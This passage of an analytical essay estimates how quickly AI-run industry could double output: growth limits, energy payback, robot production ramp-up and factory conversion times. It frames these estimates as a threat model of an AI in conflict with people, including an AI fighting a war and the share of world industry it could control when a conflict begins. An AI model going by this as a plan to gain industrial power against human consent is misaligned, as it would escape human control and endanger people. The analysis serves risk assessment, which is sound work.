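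This argument works less well against a recent survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists (69, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary) to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and that robots can help in any home or factory. The economists still forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve.

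Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth implicitly assumes that full automation won't happen. That may be true for many of these economists, because in the scenario AI is able to do most tasks but not all, and the scenario doesn't specify how widely companies use it. Their forecasts are also for GDP, while Binder's are for physical output. But the reasons they gave for expecting steady growth, such as slow adoption, policy and shortages of infrastructure, could delay full automation long after the technology exists. Binder's tables leave out this delay because they start from an economy that is already fully automated.

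### If some tasks still need people

Partial automation can still bring large gains, because people can move to the tasks that machines cannot do. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could rise by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

where *f* is the share of tasks that still need people. The number *ρ* is negative, and it is further below zero the less an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. With *ρ* at −2, which they consider pessimistic, output could rise eightfold if a quarter of tasks still needed people and 32-fold if a tenth did. At −0.4, a tenth would allow more than a 3,000-fold rise.

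Binder answers the same objection by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the formula's most pessimistic case, in which the economy needs every task in fixed proportion and the factor becomes 1/*f*. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, which would take about four years at one doubling a year.

These limits assume practically unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million digital workers. The calculation also assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to do them, which an AI in conflict with those people couldn't count on.

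Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work. They define explosive growth as output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, a rate that would double output in 2.6 years. Their estimate is therefore for growth much slower than a yearly doubling. Delays could keep growth below even the 30% threshold. For instance, output could grow 10,000-fold over 80 years at a steady 12% a year, though they think automation would take 40 years at most.

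### Whether anyone would want so much

Demand might limit growth if people run out of things to buy or insist on human teachers and musicians. According to Binder, bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. A preference for human services would hold back GDP more than factory output, because those services would take up a growing share of spending. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

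Demand matters even less in a production race, where a government or an AI would want more factories to make weapons. In peacetime the objection about demand is stronger than Binder allows, because investors who doubted they could sell the output would not build at the maximum rate.

### Whether the AI and robots will exist

The estimate assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. In August 2026 Binder wrote that current systems were not close to this. He expects capable robots to follow soon after such AI, because controlling machines has been harder than building them. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. These examples make it likely that well-controlled machines could do most factory work. They are weaker evidence that a $30,000 robot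 could replace four workers around the clock, as his main estimate requires, since full-size humanoids currently cost several times that.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and economic data so far show no sign of it. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not rising and that machines and workers still depend on each other as before. One of them also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where self-sustaining growth might show up first, and found little evidence of it.

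## How much faster could doubling become with better methods and technology?

The estimate that AI-run industry could double once a year assumes that robots would use the same methods as American companies did in 2017. Those companies faced high wages and low interest rates, so they bought durable machines that saved labour. With cheap robots and very fast growth, other methods would make more sense.

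In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, based on the fastest methods that companies use now or have used before. The fourth part, which covers only energy, allows for decades of engineering advances and estimates that the power supply could double in ten days to a month. Davidson and Hadshar also expect doubling times of days or weeks eventually, because production gets cheaper with experience and some animals multiply that fast. The shorter doubling times have weaker support.

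### Existing methods, chosen for robots

Binder makes four changes to the 2017 methods:

- Remove what exists only for people. Robots need no offices, payroll departments, staff lunches or driver's cabs. Offices account for the largest saving.
- Run every plant closer to the best. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of the gap by improving things like management and research.
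- Build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so the machine's later years add almost nothing.
- Use more labour and less machinery. In Binder's model, robots and computing cost about 8% of the wages they replace.

He is rightly most confident in the first change. The third depends on guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about how much lighter each kind of equipment could be. The fourth relies on extrapolating from studies of small wage changes to a twelvefold fall in the cost of labour.

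Binder also considers older American methods. A steel mill in 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per ton. Such methods would suit an economy with cheap robots, because its growth depends mainly on how much equipment it has to build. By his calculation, the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. For 97 products similar enough to compare, he had a computer choose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. It mostly chose the oldest methods for heavy industry and those of 1987 for machinery.

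This table shows the main results. Every row assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays and builds as fast as the fastest projects on record.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods, with nothing that serves only people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| 2017 methods, with all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 months |
| Best year's method for the most comparable products, with nothing that serves only people | 1.12 | 7 months |
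| Best year's method for all 97 products, with the first three changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 months |

Seven to nine months is better supported than four or five. The last row includes products that changed a lot between 1947 and 2017, many of which Binder can compare only by inflation-adjusted sales. Even for the most comparable products, a ton of 1947 metal counts the same as a ton of 2017 metal, regardless of quality.

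As with the yearly estimate, spending half of output on weapons or consumption would roughly double these times.

### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

Suppose a factory could produce *a* times its own value in new equipment each year, but the equipment takes *τ* years to enter service. The equipment that starts work today comes from the smaller industry of *τ* years ago, so the growth rate *g* satisfies

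*g* = *a* e^(−*gτ*)

The faster the growth, the smaller that earlier industry was compared with today's. The table shows the effect of a six-month delay.

| *a* | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 4 weeks | 3 months |

Making factories ten times as productive therefore raises the growth rate less than fourfold. To go much faster, an AI would have to shorten the delays, and some have physical limits. Concrete needs time to harden, for example, and furnace linings crack if heated too quickly.

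Mines take especially long to open. A reader of Forethought's note objected that a new mine takes more than ten years to explore and assess, then 1.8 years to plan and permit, and 2.6 years to build. A co-author asked how much of this was red tape, and replied that an industry doubling every year could keep up by building eight times as many mines every three years. This is a good answer for yearly doubling, since mining is only about 1% of output, but it fails at higher speeds. With monthly doubling, a three-year delay would span 36 doublings, so miners would have to start about 70 billion mines for every one they finished.

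### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all its energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could not grow faster than

*g* = 1 / payback time

so the doubling time cannot be shorter than ln 2, or 0.69, times the payback time. For this panel the limit is about a week.

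The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* extends the idea of payback time to other industries. A steel industry's payback time, for instance, is the time it needs to make all the steel that goes into duplicating it, including the steel in its suppliers' products. These payback times are based on American data and the assumption that robots do the work.

| Industry | Today's energy sources | All-electric, with today's solar panels |
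| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's solar panels, electricity would be by far the slowest industry to duplicate, and it alone would keep the economy's doubling time above 13 months. Before construction delays, the whole economy would double in about 17 months, compared with seven if it kept burning fossil fuels. Without better solar power or some other clean source, the gains from rearranging existing methods would depend on fossil fuels.

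Another Forethought reader made the same point, that solar panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Someone else replied that this describes current panels and isn't a law of physics. Binder's design is a detailed version of that reply.

### A solar panel that lasts one year

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for decades. If the power supply doubled every few weeks, a panel would only have to last long enough to help make several others. Binder designs one that lasts a year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll and staple to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, would turn about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. Batteries made from iron ore would supply power at night, and aluminium lines would carry electricity 1,000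 km.

If making each kilogram of material took as much energy as it does in today's industry, this system would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, or 4.3 days without the long power lines.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. In a slow economy they spread this cost over decades of output, but in a fast-growing one most factories are new. Binder had Claude design 36 light plants for the job and estimate the energy each would take. With *g* measured per day, the growth limit satisfies

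*g* (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

where the second term in the brackets is the cost of the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and supply delays raise it to 16. Across four versions of the system, with up to 12 days of transport between production steps, the range is about ten days to a month. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the doubling time before delays would be 32 days instead of 13.

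Binder assumes that robots could build most of these plants in two or three weeks, whereas Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. This assumption affects the doubling time less than one might expect. With a construction time of six months, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about five weeks, and with a full year it gives about seven.

The materials are less certain. No one yet makes this kind of double-layer perovskite cell on a large scale, and researchers have tested an important battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, compared with the 8,760 hours in a year. If the catalyst failed, a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%, but it would be a bigger problem if the panels tore in the first storm.

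### What the energy limit leaves out

Binder calculates that if energy were free but everything else stayed the same, the economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, cutting the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. These rates are upper limits, not predictions. For the economy to double in weeks, an AI would have to redesign most of the rest of industry as thoroughly as Binder redesigned solar power.

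He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

One reader of the first part thought that advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck and that doubling their production every year might be difficult, but that growth would probably still be fairly fast. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that chip makers could offset long lead times by producing more. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that his data might miss the problem by grouping chip making with a larger industry.

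An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, so chip plants in a growing economy have to start more chips than they finish. If the economy doubled once a year, they would have to start about 19% more, which is manageable. If it doubled every 16 days, they would have to start 49 times as many, so an AI would need to shorten the process or use simpler chips.

Growth this fast also could not last long. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Growing from 18 terawatts to that level would take a little over eight doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite layers need, would run out after the first two or three doublings. Seawater could supply more iodine, but the panels would probably need a new design without caesium.

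### Does experience make robots cheaper fast enough?

Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles. They have no reliable estimate of how quickly robot costs fall as cumulative production grows, so they borrow figures from other industries. Halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production in hardware, 2 to 10 in energy, and 3 in the economy as a whole. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

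Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The second doubling then takes nine and a half months, the fourth takes six months, and the twelfth, which would end about four and a half years after the start, takes four weeks. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings instead, the twelfth takes two and a half months. Twelve doublings is about the limit on Earth, since Davidson and Hadshar estimate that energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

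Davidson and Hadshar get more dramatic results by counting from the number of humanoid robots. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 when the two wrote, and sunlight could power about 100 trillion, a billion times as many. In the note for Forethought, this gives final doubling times of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest. The last result is absurd and casts doubt on the other two. Factories, mines and power stations already exist in large numbers, so their cumulative production cannot double nearly as many times. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment which gets cheaper more slowly could hold back growth.

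Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a related argument about the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They find that past automation raised output mainly because machines improve quickly, but that necessary tasks that improve slowly ("weak links") would restrain an AI growth explosion.

The borrowed figures have problems too. Davidson and Hadshar also list computer chips, for which costs supposedly halve with a fifth of a doubling in production. A reader pointed out that this would mean a 97% fall in cost each time production doubled, when the usual fall for chips is 20 to 30%. The source measures cumulative research spending, not the number of chips made. The figure of three for the whole economy is also based on research spending, so using it for robots assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

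Experience curves also mix the effects of production and time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that production and time each explained about half of the fall in the cost of American military products. If that held for robots, doublings that took months would bring much smaller savings than doublings that took years, unless AI also sped up the research that normally happens over those years.

Another of Forethought's readers thought the estimate was too slow, because a superintelligent AI should learn more from each robot it makes. One author replied that learning ten times as much per robot would bring a large one-time gain, after which costs would fall along the same curve as before. The reader answered that modern engineers can build a rope bridge at the first attempt, while people without physics might need a thousand failures. The author then accepted that AI might have a permanently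 steeper curve, or keep improving after human engineers had run out of ideas, but no one has data that could settle this.

### What fruit flies and rats show

In good conditions a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in about a day. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains for comparison because a self-copying machine would also have to behave in complicated ways. They first called days or weeks an "upper bound" on the speed of robot doubling. When a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, one of them conceded that the term was wrong. Machines might double faster than fruit flies, or more slowly if nothing as simple as a fruit fly could rebuild an economy.

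That second possibility is the main weakness of the comparison. A fruit fly makes only fruit flies, while an AI-run industry has to make excavators, furnaces, chips and every machine that produces them. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies also cannot take instructions the way a computer runs a program.

Animals also start from much better materials. One commenter noted that they eat proteins and sugars that other organisms have already made. He estimated that an animal's materials require about 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram, and industrial components about 100. One of the authors replied that duckweed, a floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and can still double in about 1.3 to 4.5 days. The commenter responded that duckweed takes its ingredients from air and water, so it doesn't have to crush rock or smelt metal, and that nearly all its cells gather light or nutrients.

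Duckweed is the better example because it runs on sunlight and can copy itself within days. But Binder's calculation is stronger evidence than any of these organisms, because it includes the smelters, power lines and batteries that an industrial economy needs.

### How long would the research take?

Binder's energy design allows for decades of engineering advances, but he does not estimate how much faster AI could make them. In his August 2026 article, he argues that AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and would transform production. These minds would help most with design. Tests would still take time, but a panel in an economy that doubled every 16 days might only need to last three months, and AI could test thousands of versions at once.

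Some older technologies have improved little for a long time. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Manufacturers still make titanium by an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. Binder's design mostly avoids this problem by using less material.

Several readers of Forethought's note expected AI to skip robot factories and go straight to machines built molecule by molecule, perhaps after a few days in one laboratory. One author gave this some chance. The note assumes AI systems that are about as capable as the best human experts but far more numerous. The readers offered no evidence that the work could take only days.

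An AI that fought a war soon after full automation would therefore probably have to use methods close to today's. For the first few years, it is more reasonable to assume a doubling time of seven months to a year and a half than one of weeks.

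## How long would the first doubling take?

A doubling time of seven months to a year and a half applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no economy today has. The United States makes far too little machinery and metal. An AI that ran every American factory would have plenty of industry but too little of the kind it needed, much as the War Production Board did in 1942.

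The conversion period is the time it takes to rearrange an economy for fast growth. Estimates range from about one year to about twenty, partly because they measure different things.

### A sector that copies itself

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder begins with a deliberately simple model. Investors set up a group of fully automated factories that reinvest everything they make, so their capital grows at the maximum growth rate *r*. The investors also buy a fraction *s* of the ordinary economy's output each year and add it to the automated sector. If *K* is the sector's capital and *Y* is the yearly output of the ordinary economy, then

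d*K*/d*t* = *rK* + *sY*

The ordinary economy stays the same size, so total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary one. If a dollar of yearly output takes *v* dollars of capital, this happens after

*T* = ln(1 + *rv*/*s*) / *r*

years. Here are the results for round figures close to the American ones, with *r* at 0.6 a year and *v* at 3.

| Fraction of output invested | Years until total output doubles |
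| --- | --- |
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

Binder gets about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%. He treats 13% as a rough maximum because the United States now spends that share of its output on buildings, equipment and housing. The rest is mostly consumer goods and services, which a robot factory can't use.

With 130 times less investment, a sector therefore needs less than three times as long. A sector growing at 0.6 a year becomes ten times larger in 3.8 years without outside investment, so cutting that investment to a tenth delays it by at most 3.8 years. The growth rate matters much more. If *r* were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the sector in the bottom row would need 23 years.

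The bottom row is probably too optimistic even at 0.6. A very small automated sector could not have its own steel mill, chip plant and machine-tool works, yet in the model it grows at full speed from the first day. The top row has a different problem, because much of that 13% pays for houses, and house builders cannot switch to making machine tools.

### Seventy-one industries

Binder's main model deals with that problem by following 71 American industries separately. Each industry can produce only as much as its equipment allows, and each needs supplies from the others. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how hard to run each industry and where to install new equipment. Consumption, imports and exports stay at today's levels, so all the extra machinery has to come from American factories.

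Over a long enough period, the quickest way to produce a lot of anything, whether electricity, shoes or tanks, is to build up machinery, metals and construction first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver with a long way to go should usually take the motorway even if it means a detour. This approach is awkward for a country at war, because it means making few weapons until late.

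Machinery and metals double within months in the model, because the country now makes so little of them. Among the industries that matter most for growth, electricity takes longest, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Since every industry needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years that output takes to multiply.

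| Case | 2x | 4x | 8x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labour costs, current use of equipment | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing included, current use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing included, emergency use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Running equipment day and night cuts 1.9 years from the first doubling but only half a year from the second. After two doublings, growth is close to its maximum rate. The third doubling takes 1.1 years at emergency use, compared with 1.0 years at the maximum rate.

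The planner achieves this by saving a far larger share of output than any country has. Investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, while consumption stays flat. By comparison, the American war programme took about 40% of output at the end of 1942. Binder concedes that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long.

### Construction delays and saving

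More realistic assumptions add a couple of years. Each cell in this table gives the years Binder finds for the first doubling of utilities' output, then the additional years for the second. All the figures are for emergency use.

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
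| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

In the middle column, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, a result Binder repeats in his August 2026 article. That result depends on round-the-clock operation. At today's hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years without delays and probably about six with them.

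Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't shorten the first doubling, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. American planners ran into a similar limit in 1942, when extra orders produced half-built plants instead of more weapons. Shifting the remaining 30% to arms would still slow growth, because much of it consists of things like health care and restaurant meals, while weapons need the same metal and machine time as new factories.

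Scrapping old buildings and equipment saves only a few months, even when Binder lets the planner recover an unrealistically large share of the materials. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, and people are using most of it. Binder also finds a negligible gain from postponing purchases of durable goods, but he puts these purchases at less than 2% of consumption, which looks low given how much households spend on cars alone. The estimate matters because halting car production was one of the main ways the United States freed factories for war.

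The first doubling could be slower or faster than the model estimates. The model starts with an economy in which robots can already replace workers and builders know how to use them, so the real start would probably be slower. But by the time such robots exist, companies will have spent years building chip plants, power stations and robot factories, which would shorten the conversion. A country that makes more machinery and metal than the United States would also start closer to the right mix of industries. China is probably such a country, though Binder's data don't cover it.

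In a market economy, higher prices would have to redirect resources as a planner otherwise would. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and bring idle factories back into use. He thinks factory employment might rise during the boom.

### People working under AI direction

Forethought's note describes an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers before robots do much of the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold in this stage. More productive workers would contribute a factor of two, better-run organisations a factor of three, and people moving into manual work another factor of two.

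If this were right, the economy would have doubled more than three times before robots mattered, and conversion would be a minor problem. But it is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The best American plants get only about 50% more output than average from the same inputs, so a threefold gain from better organisation alone looks too high. More workers can keep a factory open at night, but making ten times as much steel would also take more furnaces and electricity. Even in the Second World War, total American output did not quite double.

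### How quickly companies can build robot factories

Denain and Rivière estimate the same period by looking at what it takes to build one product, robots. They put the fastest Chinese factory construction at six to nine months, based on cases such as Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. (Binder gives 168 days for the same plant, which matches only if those are working days.) In the West, a new factory takes two years or more, so refitting a car plant is quicker, at six to ten months. Ford spent eight to ten months converting a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

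Labour would not be much of an obstacle. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 very large Tesla plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. They base the floor space on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, and assume that it will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It now makes 150 to 500 a year, so the floor-space estimate depends on at least a twelvefold improvement. Car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate requires of robots, which makes it more believable.

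A newer plant also supports the higher figure. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) describes a factory that can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, at one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. Running day and night, the plant could make about 50,000 a year if it had the parts, so making 10 million a year would take 200 such plants instead of 1,000.

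Denain and Rivière think humanoid production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, up from about 200,000 a year when demand jumps at the end of 2027. Production would have to grow 2.9x to 3.7x a year for three years, about as fast as American aircraft production grew in 1942 and 1943. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable. Their central estimate for four-legged robots, which are simpler, is 8 to 15 million a year.

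The forecast assumes human managers and leaves out robots that help build more robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to speed up production, but only after the first few waves.

Binder checks his own forecast against theirs. He projects about 20 million robots in the fourth year at emergency use and hundreds of millions by the eighth. If humanoid output reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years and then doubled annually, there would be about 12 to 22 million humanoids after four years. His early numbers are near the top of that range.

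### A car line that became a robot line

In 2026, Tesla tested the idea of converting car factories on a small scale. It planned to stop making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in early May and start making its humanoid robot, Optimus, there in late July or August, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Elon Musk warned that output would be "quite slow" at first because the robot had 10,000 unique parts and the production line was entirely new.

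Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that production had begun by late October and that the first customers might get robots in 2027. So the refit took less than six months, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range. In September Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, not necessarily all on that line. But Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the hands were breaking, suppliers could not keep up, and the robots' AI could not handle unfamiliar tasks. Ford had similar trouble at Willow Run, where output stayed low for a year after the first bomber.

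### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

The most optimistic forecasts assume that this conversion would happen everywhere at once. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reasons by weight, as Shulman did. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing roughly 1,500 kg, while a robot weighs about 80 kg. If car factories could make half as much weight in robots as they do in cars, they would produce about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks they might reach that rate in under five years.

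Without the car factories, the expansion would take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past.

One reader of his article tried to work out what a 1940s-style effort could do if governments thought humanoid robots were the key to victory. The reader recalled that combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in a year or two and then doubled annually. The reader guessed from this that robot production could grow tenfold every year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

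The reply that the wartime economies hadn't quite managed this understates the gap. American aircraft output by weight rose 64-fold in five years, while this guess requires a 100,000-fold rise. At the rate American fighter production grew, 2.8x a year, a rise that large would take about eleven years. Converting car plants is a better argument for the five-year figure, because it starts from a large existing industry instead of 10,000 robots. American tank output, much of it from converted plants, rose 89-fold from 1940 to 1943.

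With superintelligent AI in charge and governments waiving red tape, the same reader expected a billion robots a year within about one year. The reasons were roughly these:

- An AI could study decades of data from companies like Ford and Boston Dynamics, and within a week produce a plan to refit factories. Carrying it out might take six months and yield a million robots a year.
- Some companies already work much faster than their competitors. The reader's example was SpaceX, which seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, and a superintelligent AI should outdo SpaceX by at least as much.
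- AI might invent entirely new ways to make things, for which nobody can set an upper limit.

Another commenter asked whether today's robots were too clumsy for important steps in making more robots. If so, people might need more than a decade just to reach 10,000 good robots a year. A modern robot plant might also differ from a car plant more than a 1940s aircraft plant did. Others said that batteries for a billion robots a year might need ten times as much lithium as the world now produces.

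The reply to the point about robots being clumsy was that software had been the main obstacle. Robots use much the same batteries, motors and sensors as cars, and their factories don't need clean rooms. The first robots could also be slow, need plugging in and wear out after a year, as long as they could do factory work. One commenter pointed out that students had used about $30,000 of parts to build a remote-controlled robot that could cook a meal.

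Tesla's experience partly supports this answer, since its robots' AI was one of the problems, but better software would not have fixed the broken hands or the supplier shortages. A six-month refit is realistic, but going from a million robots to a billion in the next six months is unrealistic because the suppliers have to expand as well. The world's current output of precision gears would be enough for only about half a million humanoids a year. If each round of factory building takes six months, the suppliers would have to grow about 2,000-fold in the two rounds that fit in a year.

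Kokotajlo expects something almost as fast. Luisa Rodriguez says in her introduction to an interview with him that he thinks superintelligent AI would convert the car factories and create a robot economy in months.

A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* takes nearly the opposite view, and expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that can do what a person does and 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. The speaker compares this to Waymo, which has working driverless taxis but will need years to build enough of them and get approval to run them. The forecast is reasonable for peacetime, but in a war governments could waive the approvals and pay for factories before there were customers, so 10 to 20 years is probably too long for a production race.

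### Years until steady growth

These estimates put the following times between the start of automation and the stage each describes.

| Estimate | Stage reached | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binder, emergency use without delays | Whole economy growing at nearly full speed | about 4 |
| Binder, six-month delays and half of output invested | Whole economy close to full speed | 4 to 7 |
| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, before robots build robots | 3 |
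| Todd, converted car factories | A billion robots a year | under 5 |
| Todd, new factories only | A billion robots a year | about 17 |
| Todd's reader, superintelligent direction | A billion robots a year | about 1 |
| Asterisk's speaker | 100 million to a billion robots | 10 to 20 |

Only Binder's estimates describe a whole economy compounding steadily. Making a billion robots a year would not by itself double the output of mines, steel mills and power stations. At the 0.3 kilowatts that Todd gives for Optimus, a billion robots running constantly would use less than 2% of the world's energy, but they would also need machines to operate and materials to work with. Binder models how long those take to build up.

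The best-supported estimate for an economy like the American one is therefore four to seven years. An AI could raise output of particular goods much sooner, perhaps within a year, by refitting existing plants as governments did in the 1940s. The total wait could also be longer, because Binder's count begins when robots can already do every job. Building the factories that make those robots could add six months to two years.

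## How much industry could an AI control when a conflict begins?

Converting an economy for fast growth would take years, so the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on an AI's starting share, the fraction of world industrial capacity it effectively controls when the conflict begins. Today that share would be close to zero. It could be about 30% if people first handed over a large country's factories to the AI.

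An AI effectively controls a factory if production would continue after people withdrew their consent, their labour, the power supply and deliveries. The authority to give orders isn't enough. Few governments have more authority over industry than China's, which ordered factories to reopen in February 2020 after the first Covid shutdown. But *Coronavirus recovery* (Barrett, 2020) found production lines still idle more than a week later because millions of workers could not travel.

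An AI's control of industry can also be temporary. A plant with its own generators and a month's stock of parts could run for a month without outside supplies. After that it would need new supplies, many of which would still come from people.

### Robots and workers today

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026), from the IFR, the robot makers' trade federation. That was 9% more than a year earlier, a rate that doubles the number in eight years. The federation also reports 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, which implies about 330 million such employees worldwide. The true number of employees may be a little lower, because some industrial robots work outside manufacturing. Even South Korea, the most automated country, has only about one robot for every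 nine manufacturing employees.

| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| People employed in manufacturing | about 330 million |
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 5 million |
| Robotic arms made in 2025 | 570,000 |
| Four-legged robots made in 2025 | 81,000 |
| Humanoid robots made in 2025 | 16,000 |
| Humanoid robots shipped, January to September 2026 | 38,000 |

Denain and Rivière estimated the production figures for 2025. The 2026 figure comes from the market research firm Counterpoint, as reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

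Other counts of humanoids differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint's 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. These groups may define humanoids differently.

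Few of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories. More than 60% were for entertainment, research and the collection of training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots in total. Shipments rose to more than 16,000 in the third quarter, but most of that growth came from robots serving the public in places like parks and shops, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

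Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids for the whole year, which would bring the world's total to roughly 70,000. If each could do the work of four factory employees, as Binder assumes for his future $30,000 robot, they would replace 280,000 people, less than 0.1% of the manufacturing workforce. The highest Chinese count might double that figure. Toyota estimates that automating its factories alone could take 400,000 robots, according to Automation World's *Quick Take* (2026). That is two thirds of the number installed in factories worldwide in 2025.

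### Factories that run with few people

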